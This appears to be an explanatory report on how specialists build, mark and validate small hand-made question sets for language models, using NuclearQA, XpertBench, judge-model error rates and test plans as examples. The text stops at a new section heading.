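# Small hand-made question sets for testing language models in specialist fields: how they are built and checked, and how leaked questions distort them

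## What is a small hand-made question set for, and what does a score on it claim?

A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions that researchers use to score language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question has a reference answer, which the makers of the set count as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly by that standard. The best-known sets have thousands of questions on many subjects. Specialists who want to know what a model can do in their own field often write a much smaller set by hand, with a few dozen to a few hundred questions.

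*Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical small hand-made question set, NuclearQA, which has 100 questions written by experts in nuclear science. One question asks how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom contains (146). Another asks why some reactor designs include poison rods, which absorb neutrons. Anyone can check a reply to the first question against the key because it has a single short answer, but an expert has to judge replies to the second.

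### How a model comes to know a field

A language model's knowledge comes from text. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of its development, developers train the model on a collection of material that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples. With text, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. When the prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Developers don't enter facts one by one, but a model cannot reliably predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" without having stored the answer in some usable form.

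A model will tend to do well in fields with plenty of text. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, point out that medicine and law are among the professions with the most text on the web. Knowledge of how to run a reactor is mostly in regulatory filings, vendors' manuals and power companies' procedures, much of it proprietary or hard to find. A model that passes a medical exam may therefore do badly on a reactor operator's exam.

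An adapted model is a general model that somebody has changed for one field. One of the two main ways to adapt a model is to train it further, which alters its weights. Developers can continue training it to predict the next word, using text from the field, which *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued pretraining. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained this way on law books, academic papers, statutes, court rulings and contracts. Or developers can train the model on questions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) fine-tuned a small open model from Google on 4,441 first-aid questions and answers, which took only 75 minutes on one graphics card.

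The other way is retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. A program searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Developers often combine the two methods, and the gains can be large. Hwang and colleagues tested an open model with 31 billion weights on 697 questions from past papers of the US reactor operators' exam. The model answered 52% correctly before it was adapted, and 80% after fine-tuning and with retrieved passages from the government's engineering handbooks. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

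### Why specialists write their own questions

The well-known tests are little help to someone who needs to check whether adapting a model worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Scores that high make it hard to tell two good models apart, and few of the questions cover any one specialist field. Acharya and colleagues complained in 2023 that the general sets drew on trivia shows, school and college texts, and news, which left hardly any tests for narrow fields.

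Even a set that includes professional questions can be too broad to use for a single profession. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that the developers of Alice AI, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, had specialist questions in their own general test, but its scope made performance in any one field difficult to assess. They had separate sets written for medicine and law. A specialist set can also have too few questions in some of its subfields. FrontierMath, a collection of around 300 hard mathematics problems, is divided into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

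A test may also not resemble the work specialists do. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) observed in *CUAD* that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about law does not help lawyers do their job. The remark applied to MMLU, an earlier test whose development Hendrycks had led.

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) argues for making benchmarks by hand because a benchmark is an exam, and someone with authority in the field has to decide what a correct answer is. People can compile a dataset, by contrast, from existing records such as logs or publications. Few people have all four kinds of expertise that the paper lists for the job: knowledge of the field, the engineering to encode and score the test, the statistics to make it representative, and the practical skill to run it.

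The paper is right that a benchmark needs a competent person or body to vouch for its answers, but it goes too far in saying that humans must write benchmarks from scratch. Hwang and colleagues took theirs from a regulator's old exam papers, and Salvi and colleagues wrote 41 first-aid questions with the help of an AI model. Both teams still needed that kind of authority. A medical professional reviewed every first-aid question against published resuscitation guidelines.

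### How small, and at what cost

The sets stay small mainly because competent people are expensive. The standard example is CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts in which law students, with experienced lawyers checking their work, marked the clauses a lawyer would want to review. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on the statistics of small tests, gives CUAD's estimated cost as around $2 million.

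Hendrycks and colleagues calculated the figure from the 9,283 pages of contracts in CUAD. Each page had at least four reviews of five to ten minutes each, which makes between 3,100 and 6,200 hours of work. At their assumed rate of $500 an hour, that comes to between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. The rate reflects the prices of large law firms, but students did the labelling, so the actual bill may have been much lower. CUAD is also far bigger than the sets discussed here, with some 13,000 labelled clauses. Still, the work takes hours whatever the rate, and every added item takes more. For the Alice AI sets, one expert wrote each question, a second answered it without seeing the first one's answer, and a third stepped in where the two disagreed.

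Checking can shrink a question set after it is written. In *Xpertbench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. Their scoring method required experts to mark sample answers first and senior experts to check the marks. Because this was laborious, they ran their main evaluation on a subset of 245 tasks, XpertBench-Gold.

A question set can also be small because the source material is limited. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turns a detective board game into a test of reasoning. Twelve of the game's cases were suitable. One served as practice for the human players, and the other eleven yielded 37 questions.

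The table lists these with some other small tests. The sizes of AIME, the LangChain test, MLE-bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified come from Bowyer and colleagues, and the other sizes come from the makers of each set.

| Question set | What it tests | Questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 15 |
| LangChain tool-use test | operating other software | 20 |
| Watson & Holmes | solving detective cases | 37 |
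| HandsOnAid | first aid | 41 |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning contests | 75 |
| NuclearQA | nuclear science | 100 |
| XpertBench-Gold | professional tasks in several fields | 245 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | about 300 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software engineering | 500 |

Bowyer and colleagues say that as models master the large, easy tests, researchers and companies turn to narrower tests that have better questions, but often only tens to hundreds of them per task. Acharya and colleagues chose not to use automatic question-writing or crowdsourcing, and accepted a small number of questions for the sake of quality.

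### From the score to the claim

As a running example, suppose that a team of specialists writes 100 questions about its field. A general model answers 62 of them correctly. The team then adapts the model to the field, and it answers 70 of the same 100 questions correctly. In its abstract, the team would write that "adaptation improved accuracy by 8 points". These are percentage points, meaning 8 more correct answers per 100 questions, which is a relative rise of about 13%.

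For example, Salvi and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised their model's mean score on the 41 first-aid questions from 1.26 to 2.34, on a scale from 0 to 5, and that adding retrieval raised it to 2.51.

A score on 100 questions is meant as a claim about the much larger pool of possible questions that they represent. A reader of the abstract wants to know how the model will do on other questions of the same kind, such as those a colleague will type in next month. Hardly anyone cares about the 100 questions themselves, since the team already has the answers. As a statement about those questions alone, the score is simple arithmetic, and someone could dispute it only by disputing the marking.

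In most fields no one could list the contents of this pool, but for American reactor operators it was written down. Hwang and colleagues describe two banks of exam questions kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one for each main type of reactor, with more than 2,100 questions in each. A single exam paper had 50 questions, of which 40 came straight from the bank, five were altered from it and five were new. A candidate who scored 80% passed this part of the licensing process. The examiners used those 50 questions only as evidence of how the candidate would handle the rest of the bank and the physics and engineering it covered.

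In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two readings of a score separate names. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed list of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. Generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty because other questions from the same pool would have given a different score. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the running example, the adapted model could certainly be better on these 100 questions while it remained uncertain whether it was better in the field at large.

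The team's questions were not drawn at random from the pool, so the team cannot generalise from its list in the way an opinion poll generalises from a thousand voters to millions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the statistical reasoning behind such generalisations. Under suitable conditions, such as the test items being a random sample from an underlying population, the law of large numbers makes the error on the test an estimate of the error to expect elsewhere. The number of items needed depends on how exact the claim is. A pollster can draw names from a register, but the author of a hand-made set has no register of questions. The questions are the ones that occurred to a few experts, who may have had good reasons for their choice.

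It is also not always obvious which pool of questions a set belongs to. The Alice AI developers gave priority to topics that users often ask about and on which their current model made significant errors. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a score on the resulting set is likely to underestimate the model's accuracy on everyday medical or legal queries. Hwang and colleagues limit their claim to generic knowledge because the part of the operators' exam they used leaves out emergency procedures and the rules of particular plants.

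Describing the adapted model as "improved" can also mislead, because readers will take it to mean that the model knows more, and a score can rise for other reasons. When Salvi and colleagues fine-tuned their first-aid model, its average answer shrank from 134 words to 43, close to the length of the answers it had trained on. Some of the gain may come from a style of answering that suited the marking scheme, and the total score doesn't show how much came from that and how much from new knowledge of first aid.

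Even when the pool and the meaning of "improved" are settled, the inference from 100 questions to the field can fail in four ways. The questions may not represent the field, so that the 8-point gain holds only for the part they cover. Some reference answers may be wrong, so that a model loses marks for a correct answer or gains them for repeating the experts' mistake. A hundred questions may be too few to distinguish a gain of 8 points from luck in the choice of questions. The model's training data may also have included the questions or close versions of them, which is called contamination, and the model may then answer correctly from memory.

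## How are the questions written, and how are answers marked?

A team that writes a question set first has to decide what a correct answer should show. NuclearQA is meant to test whether a model understands nuclear science. An earlier nuclear set, NQuAD, asked about short paragraphs that contained the answers, so a model could do well just by reading carefully. NuclearQA includes questions that no single passage answers. XpertBench is meant to test professional work instead, and its question writers were trained to tell an exam question from a task that an employer or client would set.

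Either aim is reasonable, but a team that doesn't choose one will probably write questions of both kinds, and then it will be unclear what the total score measures.

### Authors, sources and drafts

Question writers need to know the field well enough to defend their answers. *Xpertbench* required at least three years of professional experience, an exam in the subject and a trial task reviewed by a senior specialist. It also limited each writer to three tasks. The American Public Power Association reports that 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics for a test of knowledge about electric power, an average of about 22 per expert. Small sets rarely spread the work so widely. If three people write 100 questions, each person's preferences affect about a third of the score.

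Authors can write questions from scratch or base them on old exams or textbooks. Writing from scratch, as in NuclearQA, gives them the most control but takes the most time. Old exam papers come with official answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 38,000 questions from the exams that Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists take. Textbooks supply both facts and exercises. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,239 nuclear questions from a single textbook.

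Real enquiries are closest to what users will ask. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gathered 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and the officials' replies. One person asked something an examiner would be unlikely to think of: whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area that decides if a storey is legally "windowless". But such replies go out of date as the law changes. Korea split its fire code in two in 2022, and Chae and colleagues had to fix the collection of laws that accompanied their questions at a single date, 30 April 2025.

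Question writers should submit more than a question and an answer. Question writers for XpertBench also described the work situation, the background knowledge and the output they expected. For a short factual question, a useful record includes the source of the answer, the date on which it was true, the writer's estimate of difficulty, and a sentence or two on why the answer is right, so that a second expert can challenge the reasoning later. The difficulty estimate is most useful if the writer records it before trying the question on any model, because a question that a chatbot has just failed tends to look hard.

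Editing removes faults that the question writer did not intend. Chae and colleagues had a model write 5,091 further questions, each meant to require two linked legal documents. They threw out 1,076 that could be answered from the first document alone. They also deleted questions with phrases such as "according to the text provided", which make no sense to a reader who has no text. Hand-written questions can also have both of these faults.

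### NuclearQA, a worked case

Acharya and colleagues explained each of their choices for NuclearQA. They first considered using software to extract questions from text. This would have been much cheaper, but they found the questions too poor and doubted that questions a model could produce would properly test similar models. The tools they cited dated from 2011 and 2021. Language models can now write usable questions, and Yuchi and colleagues used one for part of NuclearQAv2, so the objection about quality is now much weaker. The objection about testing similar models still has some force, since a model is likely to ask about things that models know.

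They also considered crowdsourcing, which means paying members of the public online to write questions, but decided that the public could not write technical questions about nuclear science. The experts wrote the questions instead and balanced them along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Share of the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | easy 31%, medium 33%, hard 36% |
| Question format | short answer 75%, open-ended 25% |
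| Answer format | one correct answer 60%, several required parts 30%, open to interpretation 10% |
| Answer type | number 17%, scientific term 26%, number with scientific term 20%, general 37% |

The experts wrote a well-rounded exam without setting quotas in advance, then adjusted the proportions at the end. They judged difficulty by what someone in the nuclear field would find hard, regardless of what a computer might. One question asks for the three main subatomic particles, and a complete answer must name the proton, neutron and electron. Another asks how many uranium-235 atoms there are in a cubic centimetre of natural uranium. None of the four dimensions is a topic, so the percentages don't show how many questions concern reactors and how many concern radiation.

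Acharya and colleagues had an expert read and score every answer because the usual automatic measures give partial credit for partly matching text. Under those measures, "H" would count as half right for the symbol for helium, which is He. Numerical answers were also a problem, since 7.99 is wrong for oxygen's atomic number, just as 7 is, because an atomic number has to be whole. The expert gave a 5 to correct answers, 4 to partially correct ones (such as naming two of six required items), 3 to incorrect answers related to the question, 2 to unrelated answers about nuclear matters, and 1 to answers that were nonsensical or off the subject.

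| Expert's score | Llama 2 | Flan-T5 | Galactica | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 27 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 (partially correct) | 10 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 (wrong but related) | 21 | 50 | 29 | 11 |
| 2 (unrelated) | 10 | 18 | 23 | 48 |
| 1 (nonsense) | 32 | 6 | 19 | 32 |
| Mean of all 100 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 2.84 | 2.02 |

The ranking depends on the measure used. Meta's Llama 2 had twice as many correct answers as Google's Flan-T5, but Flan-T5 had the higher mean score. Half of Flan-T5's answers were wrong but related and earned three points each, while nearly a third of Llama 2's were nonsense and earned one point each. Acharya and colleagues ranked the models by correct answers first, as Olympic medal tables rank countries by golds, and put Llama 2 on top.

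That was the better choice, because the mean gives a related wrong answer 60% of the credit of a correct one, and few people who ask about reactor safety would agree with that. A plausible error may do more harm than nonsense, which the reader can recognise. The mean score would then favour the more dangerous model. A team should choose its measure before it sees the results.

The scores are out of date. The largest of the four models had 7 billion weights, and by June 2026 Yuchi and colleagues were reporting 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on their larger set.

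### What makes a good question

A good multiple-choice question has one answer that experts can defend, wrong options that would tempt someone who doesn't know, and no wording that gives the answer away. NuclearQA's question about the number of neutrons in a uranium-238 atom would work well as multiple choice. The correct answer is 146, and the wrong options could be 143 (the figure for uranium-235), 92 (the number of protons) and 238 (protons and neutrons together), each of which a student might choose by mistake. If the wrong options were 3, 12 and 5,000, a model could pick 146 just from the fact that uranium is a heavy element.

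Question writers can also leave less obvious cues. They often make the correct option longer and more carefully qualified than the others, or write wrong options that don't fit the grammar of the question. Models pick up on such patterns. Lasik and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Balepur and colleagues gave models the options without the question. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. A team can run the same test on its own set before publishing it. The test is particularly important for adapted models, because a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions may learn the habits of question writers along with the facts.

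The prompt can also give cues. Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to choose whichever letter the instructions gave as a sample answer, so they removed the sample. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters also helps, because a model that tends to pick one letter then scores no higher for it.

A model can answer even a perfect multiple-choice question correctly by chance. If it guesses blindly among four options whenever it can't work out the answer, it will get about a quarter of those questions right. If the 100 questions of the running example were of this kind, the original model's score of 62 would consist of about 49 questions answered without guessing and 13 lucky guesses. The adapted model's 70 would consist of 60 answered without guessing and 10 lucky guesses. The 8-point gain in score would therefore reflect a gain of nearly 11 points on questions answered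 without guessing. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so the true figures would differ, but a gain in multiple-choice accuracy is still not equivalent to the same gain on questions without options.

To find out how much the multiple-choice format helps models, Lasik and colleagues rewrote about two thirds of their exam questions. In some, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". In others, the model had to list every true statement and got credit only if the list was exactly right. They turned others into open questions. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones. EPRI (2026), the research institute behind the electric power questions, found that leading models scored 83 to 86% on its multiple-choice questions and about 27 points less on open ones. Some of the drop on the rewritten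 exams must come from harder tasks, since listing every true statement takes more knowledge than picking one option out of five. Still, people who use a chatbot at work rarely give it options to choose from, so open questions are closer to how they use it.

Short-answer questions avoid these cues, but the writers have to rule out every unintended reading. One NuclearQA question asks which two particles are emitted after a gamma ray undergoes pair production. The expected answer is presumably an electron and a positron. But the positron soon annihilates with another electron, releasing two photons, so a physicist who took "after" literally could defend "two photons". Asking which two particles pair production creates would remove the ambiguity. A question with a numerical answer should also specify the unit and precision, and one with a list as its answer should specify the number of items.

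Removing the options from a multiple-choice exam question can create the same problem, because the options often showed what kind of answer the examiner wanted. Lasik and colleagues gave medical experts 1,200 answers to mark, and in 167 cases the experts rejected the question itself as unclear, outdated or otherwise invalid. Some models had based their answers on a sensible reading of the question that the examiner had not intended.

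### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Question writers who want a hard test often try each draft question on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, used this method in 2018, before today's chatbots. One section contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that looked up text and one that counted which words occur together. The *Xpertbench* team told its task writers to aim for low pass rates, then selected the tasks that gave leading models substantial trouble.

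The method leaves room for models to improve. The best model on XpertBench had a success rate of 66%. On a test where every model already scores 95%, an adapted model could gain at most five percentage points.

Removing the questions that a model answers correctly biases the set against that model. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 620 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and 500 of those are the same questions. If the question writers keep only the 380 that A got wrong, A scores zero on the final set, while B gets 120 right and scores 32%. Running A again would raise its score a little, because a model's answers vary between attempts, but the comparison would still be unfair.

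This problem is worse for an adapted model. If the team in the running example had used its original model as the filter, that model would score zero, and the adapted version could only match or beat it. Any change that altered the model's answers, even at random, would look like an improvement. The AI2 question set largely avoided this problem because the two simple programs used to filter it were not serious competitors. A team that wants hard questions can likewise filter them with a model it doesn't intend to compare, and it should name that model. Or it can let experts judge the difficulty, as in NuclearQA.

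Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in the set. If 50 of 1,000 drafts have wrong reference answers, and the filter model fails all of those and 38% of the rest, 411 questions remain and the share with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to 12%. Experts therefore need to check the answers after filtering, even if they checked them before.

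### Marking by rule

The simplest way to mark an answer is exact match, in which a program accepts the model's answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. This works well when the answer is a letter or "yes", but for anything longer the score also depends on whether the model uses the expected format. "146", "146 neutrons" and "one hundred and forty-six" are all correct, but only one of them matches. Ignoring capitals and punctuation solves part of the problem, but a model fine-tuned on terse answers will still tend to score higher than one that writes full sentences, even if both know the same facts.

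Numerical answers need a tolerance. Yuchi and colleagues accept anything within 15% of the reference answer, to allow for rounding and slightly different constants. That is sensible for a long calculation but far too generous for a count. On NuclearQA's neutron question, it would allow 143, the answer for the wrong isotope. It would also allow 7 as the atomic number of oxygen. The question about the number of uranium-235 atoms in a cubic centimetre needs a tolerance of 2 or 3%, because published figures for the density of uranium vary enough to change the answer, about 3.5 × 10²⁰, by around 1%. The person who writes each question is in the best position to set its tolerance.

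Word overlap is another automatic method. The usual version, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "146", the correct answer "A uranium-238 atom contains 146 neutrons" scores 33%, because the program drops the "A" and only one of the five remaining words matches. If the reference is "electron and positron", the wrong answer "electron and neutron" scores 67%.

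Newer scores on NuclearQA use F1, although the benchmark's makers objected to that measure. In *KAERI-GPT*, Yeom and Yu (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on the documents of a Korean nuclear research institute. Its average F1 on the 100 questions was 34.5%, against 29.8% for the same model before adaptation and 31.3% for GPT-4. These figures can't be compared with Llama 2's 27 correct answers, because F1 doesn't count correct answers. The gain of nearly five points may partly reflect shorter replies or wording closer to the reference answers. Yeom and Yu also tested the model on a separate 100-question licensing exam, which gives better evidence because it was multiple choice and marked by exact match. The model's score on that exam rose from 46 to 56 after adaptation.

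More elaborate measures of similarity may do no better. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions, on a five-point scale of faithfulness to an expert's reference answer. Automatic similarity scores explained less than 2% of the variation in the human ratings. The human ratings are also an imperfect guide to correctness, because they measured closeness to a single reference answer. Eight of the ten chatbots averaged below 2 out of 5, but some of their answers may have been correct in a way that the reference did not mention.

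### Marking by experts

The standard way to mark answers to open questions is to have an expert read them. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 484 experts in 32 fields judged models' answers to questions they had supplied themselves. The person who wrote a question knows best what it was meant to test, but is also the most attached to the expected answer.

Experts agree more on whether short answers are correct than on what marks long answers deserve. Lasik and colleagues asked six medical experts to judge short answers as right or wrong, and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. After they excluded one expert whose judgements were out of line, kappa on the shared questions was 0.92. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution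 were almost 24 points apart on average, which is comparable to the differences of several grade points known from German law exams.

Teams that mark their own adapted model's answers have an interest in the outcome. In the running example, the same people may have written the questions, trained the model and marked its answers. They should at least remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before marking. Markers may still be able to tell the models apart if one writes three times as much as the other.

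### Marking by another model

Expert time is expensive, so many teams now use a second language model, called a judge, to mark answers. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), three judges from OpenAI and Google marked 100 free-text answers about mobile networks. Each judge received the question, the model's answer and explanation, and the reference answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect" with a one-sentence reason. The instructions were to rely mainly on its own knowledge of telecommunications and use the reference answer only as a guide. This helps when a correct answer differs from the reference, but the judge's own knowledge then limits the marking, and specialists usually write a question set because they don't trust models' knowledge of their field.

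A judge can make two kinds of error, rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out what these do to a score:

recorded accuracy = (true accuracy × share of right answers accepted) + (true error rate × share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The original model answers 62% of the questions correctly, so it gets 60.8 points from right answers and 3.8 from wrong ones, for a recorded score of 64.6%. The adapted model gets 68.6 and 3.0 points, for a recorded score of 71.6%. Both scores are too high, and the measured gain is 7 points instead of the true 8.

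The gain shrinks because the worse model gives more wrong answers and so gets more undeserved marks. The recorded gain equals the true gain multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. With these error rates, the judge scores a model too high if its true accuracy is below 83% and too low if it is above. A team that knows the rates can recover the true scores, 62 and 70, by subtracting 10 points from each recorded score and dividing by 0.88.

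This all assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models, which may not be true. Suppose it accepts 20% of the adapted model's wrong answers because fine-tuning has made them sound like the reference answers. The adapted model's recorded score becomes 74.6%, and the recorded gain becomes 10 points. If adaptation had changed only the style, so that both models' true score was 62%, the recorded gain would still be almost 4 points. The bias can also run the other way, because judges tend to favour long answers and fine-tuning often makes answers shorter.

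Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it marked one model and only 0.09 when it marked the other. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on one model can then make the comparison less accurate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

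### How well do judges agree with experts?

When language models mark the answers, their agreement with experts varies widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated model judges' scores with experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and were lowest for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts marked on several dimensions. A high correlation doesn't rule out systematic error, because a judge that scored every answer one point higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

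Markers agree most when people have broken the marking into small, definite decisions. For *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, three judges and a human security expert scored the same work against a detailed marking scheme. They differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints, and their correlation was 0.96. *Xpertbench* also used detailed schemes, mostly with 15 to 40 yes-or-no checkpoints per task. Models drafted the schemes, experts rewrote them and weighted each checkpoint, and a second expert reviewed the result.

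Judges that have only a reference answer to go by agree moderately well with experts. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between a judge and experts who scored answers from 0 to 5. Lasik and colleagues found a kappa of 0.65 between experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which marked answers to Polish medical questions as right or wrong. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers, and the model accepted 270.

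Those totals and the kappa imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected about 33 that they accepted. It therefore accepted 85% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. At these rates, the running example's scores of 62% and 70% would become 58.7% and 64.3%, reducing the gain from 8 points to 5.5. A senior physician reviewed a sample of the disagreements and found some answers with invented medical terms, and others that contained the expected phrase but added an unnecessary remark that was wrong. The judge tended to check for the expected phrase and miss errors in the rest of the answer.

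Model judges do worst when they have to compare good answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and leading models compared the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists' ratings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several model judges did not help, and the correlation for the group was slightly below zero.

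A team that uses a judge therefore has to test it on the team's own questions and on answers from the models being compared. Testing it on human-written answers is not enough. *BenGER* compared the marks of the judge GPT-5.4-mini with those of a single legal expert. The judge passed a formal test of whether it could replace a human marker when people had written the solutions, but failed when models had written them.

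For a small set, this testing removes most of the saving. Lee and colleagues calculate that with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a team may need about 200 expert-marked answers to estimate a model's true accuracy to within a range of 10 points. If two models each answer 100 questions, an expert could mark all 200 answers instead, and the team wouldn't need the judge.

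## Can a hundred questions represent a field?

A question set can give a misleading score if it leaves out a large part of the field, even if the questions are clear and every answer is marked correctly. In educational testing, a test has content validity if it represents all the important parts of what it claims to measure. A driving test that never took the candidate through a junction, for example, would lack content validity.

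Gaps of this kind are common in tests of language models. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds questions on a given subject among 70,000 examples from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. In a search for tasks that involve writing a Python function, a model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for Go, another programming language. A high overall score for "programming" on these benchmarks is therefore good evidence of skill in Python but weak evidence of skill in Go.

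### The test plan

*Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) lists the usual steps for giving a test content validity. The test's makers define the field and its parts, decide how difficult or abstract the questions should be, write a pool of questions for each part, and set each part's share of the test. They can record these decisions in a test plan, a grid of topics and skill types with a target number of questions in each cell. Here is an invented plan for 100 questions on nuclear science.

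| Topic | Recall a fact | Calculate | Judge a situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor physics | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| Reactor operation and safety | 8 | 4 | 13 | 25 |
| Fuel and materials | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Radiation protection | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Waste and decommissioning | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 35 | 100 |

A reactor physicist working without a plan might write 40 questions on reactor physics because they come easily. A plan lets the team see which areas have no questions before it tests any models.

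The mix of question types matters as much as the mix of subfields. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 359 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering. It labelled 195 questions as conceptual and 164 as experimental, meaning that the answer depends on knowing how to design, run or interpret an experiment. Most models did worse on the experimental questions. But Ye and colleagues added the labels after collecting the questions, and the mix of types differs between subfields. A low score in a subfield may therefore reflect the topic or simply a larger share of experimental questions. Planning the same mix for every subfield would have made the subfields easier to compare.

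### Where the topics and their shares come from

To choose the subfields for BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues started with how universities divide up bioengineering. They took about 120 universities from two world rankings, read the departments' websites and noted which subfields each university worked in. After merging labels that meant much the same thing, they had 21 subfields and a category for rarer ones. They then recruited research groups through their academic networks, starting with the most common subfields. They kept only the 11 subfields in which at least two groups took part, so that one group could later check the other's questions.

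The two-group rule is sensible for checking answers, but it harms topic coverage. It removed ten of the 21 subfields, partly because of whom the organisers knew. The rule is more likely to exclude small and new subfields, which have fewer groups to recruit, and a model may well know least about those. Some questions from outside the remaining 11 subfields went into an uncategorised group, which helps a little. The survey also covered only universities, so it could have missed work done mainly in hospitals or companies.

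The rule also doesn't control how much each subfield counts. Ye and colleagues asked each group for about 20 multiple-choice questions, so a subfield with four groups would count about twice as much in the total score as a subfield with two, whatever its importance. They also acknowledge that because a few groups wrote all the questions in each subfield, differences in scores between subfields may partly reflect who wrote the questions.

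Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Domain-Specific LLM Benchmark Construction*, take the topics from the field's texts instead. Their method, Comp-Comp, uses a program that turns each passage and each question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they lie close together, like places on a map. The method then estimates how densely the passages and the questions lie around each point and compares the two:

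gap = log (density of texts ÷ density of questions)

If a region holds 4% of the texts but only 1% of the questions, the ratio is about 4 and its logarithm is positive, so the region has too few questions. Where the densities are equal, the logarithm is zero. Software writes new questions from passages in the larger gaps, and then the comparison starts again.

Chen and colleagues used Comp-Comp to build XUBench, a set of 24,883 questions about one university. Software generated most of them, but a team with 100 hand-written questions could use the same comparison to find gaps and ask an expert to fill them.

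The weakness of the method is that the amount of text on a topic may be a poor measure of its importance. By Chen and colleagues' counts, 13,898 of the XUBench questions, or 56%, come from information about the university's staff. Such records are easy to turn into questions, for example about which professors graduated from a given school, but it is unlikely that more than half of what people want to know about a university concerns its staff. Chen and colleagues also added questions from help pages and online forums to reflect what users ask, and these make up 11% of the set.

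BioEVAL's survey counts where people work on a topic, and Comp-Comp measures how much they have written about it. But a team that wants a score to predict how a model will do with real users needs to know what those users ask, and the best guide to that is past enquiries, such as those to South Korea's fire agency.

### Asking a panel of experts

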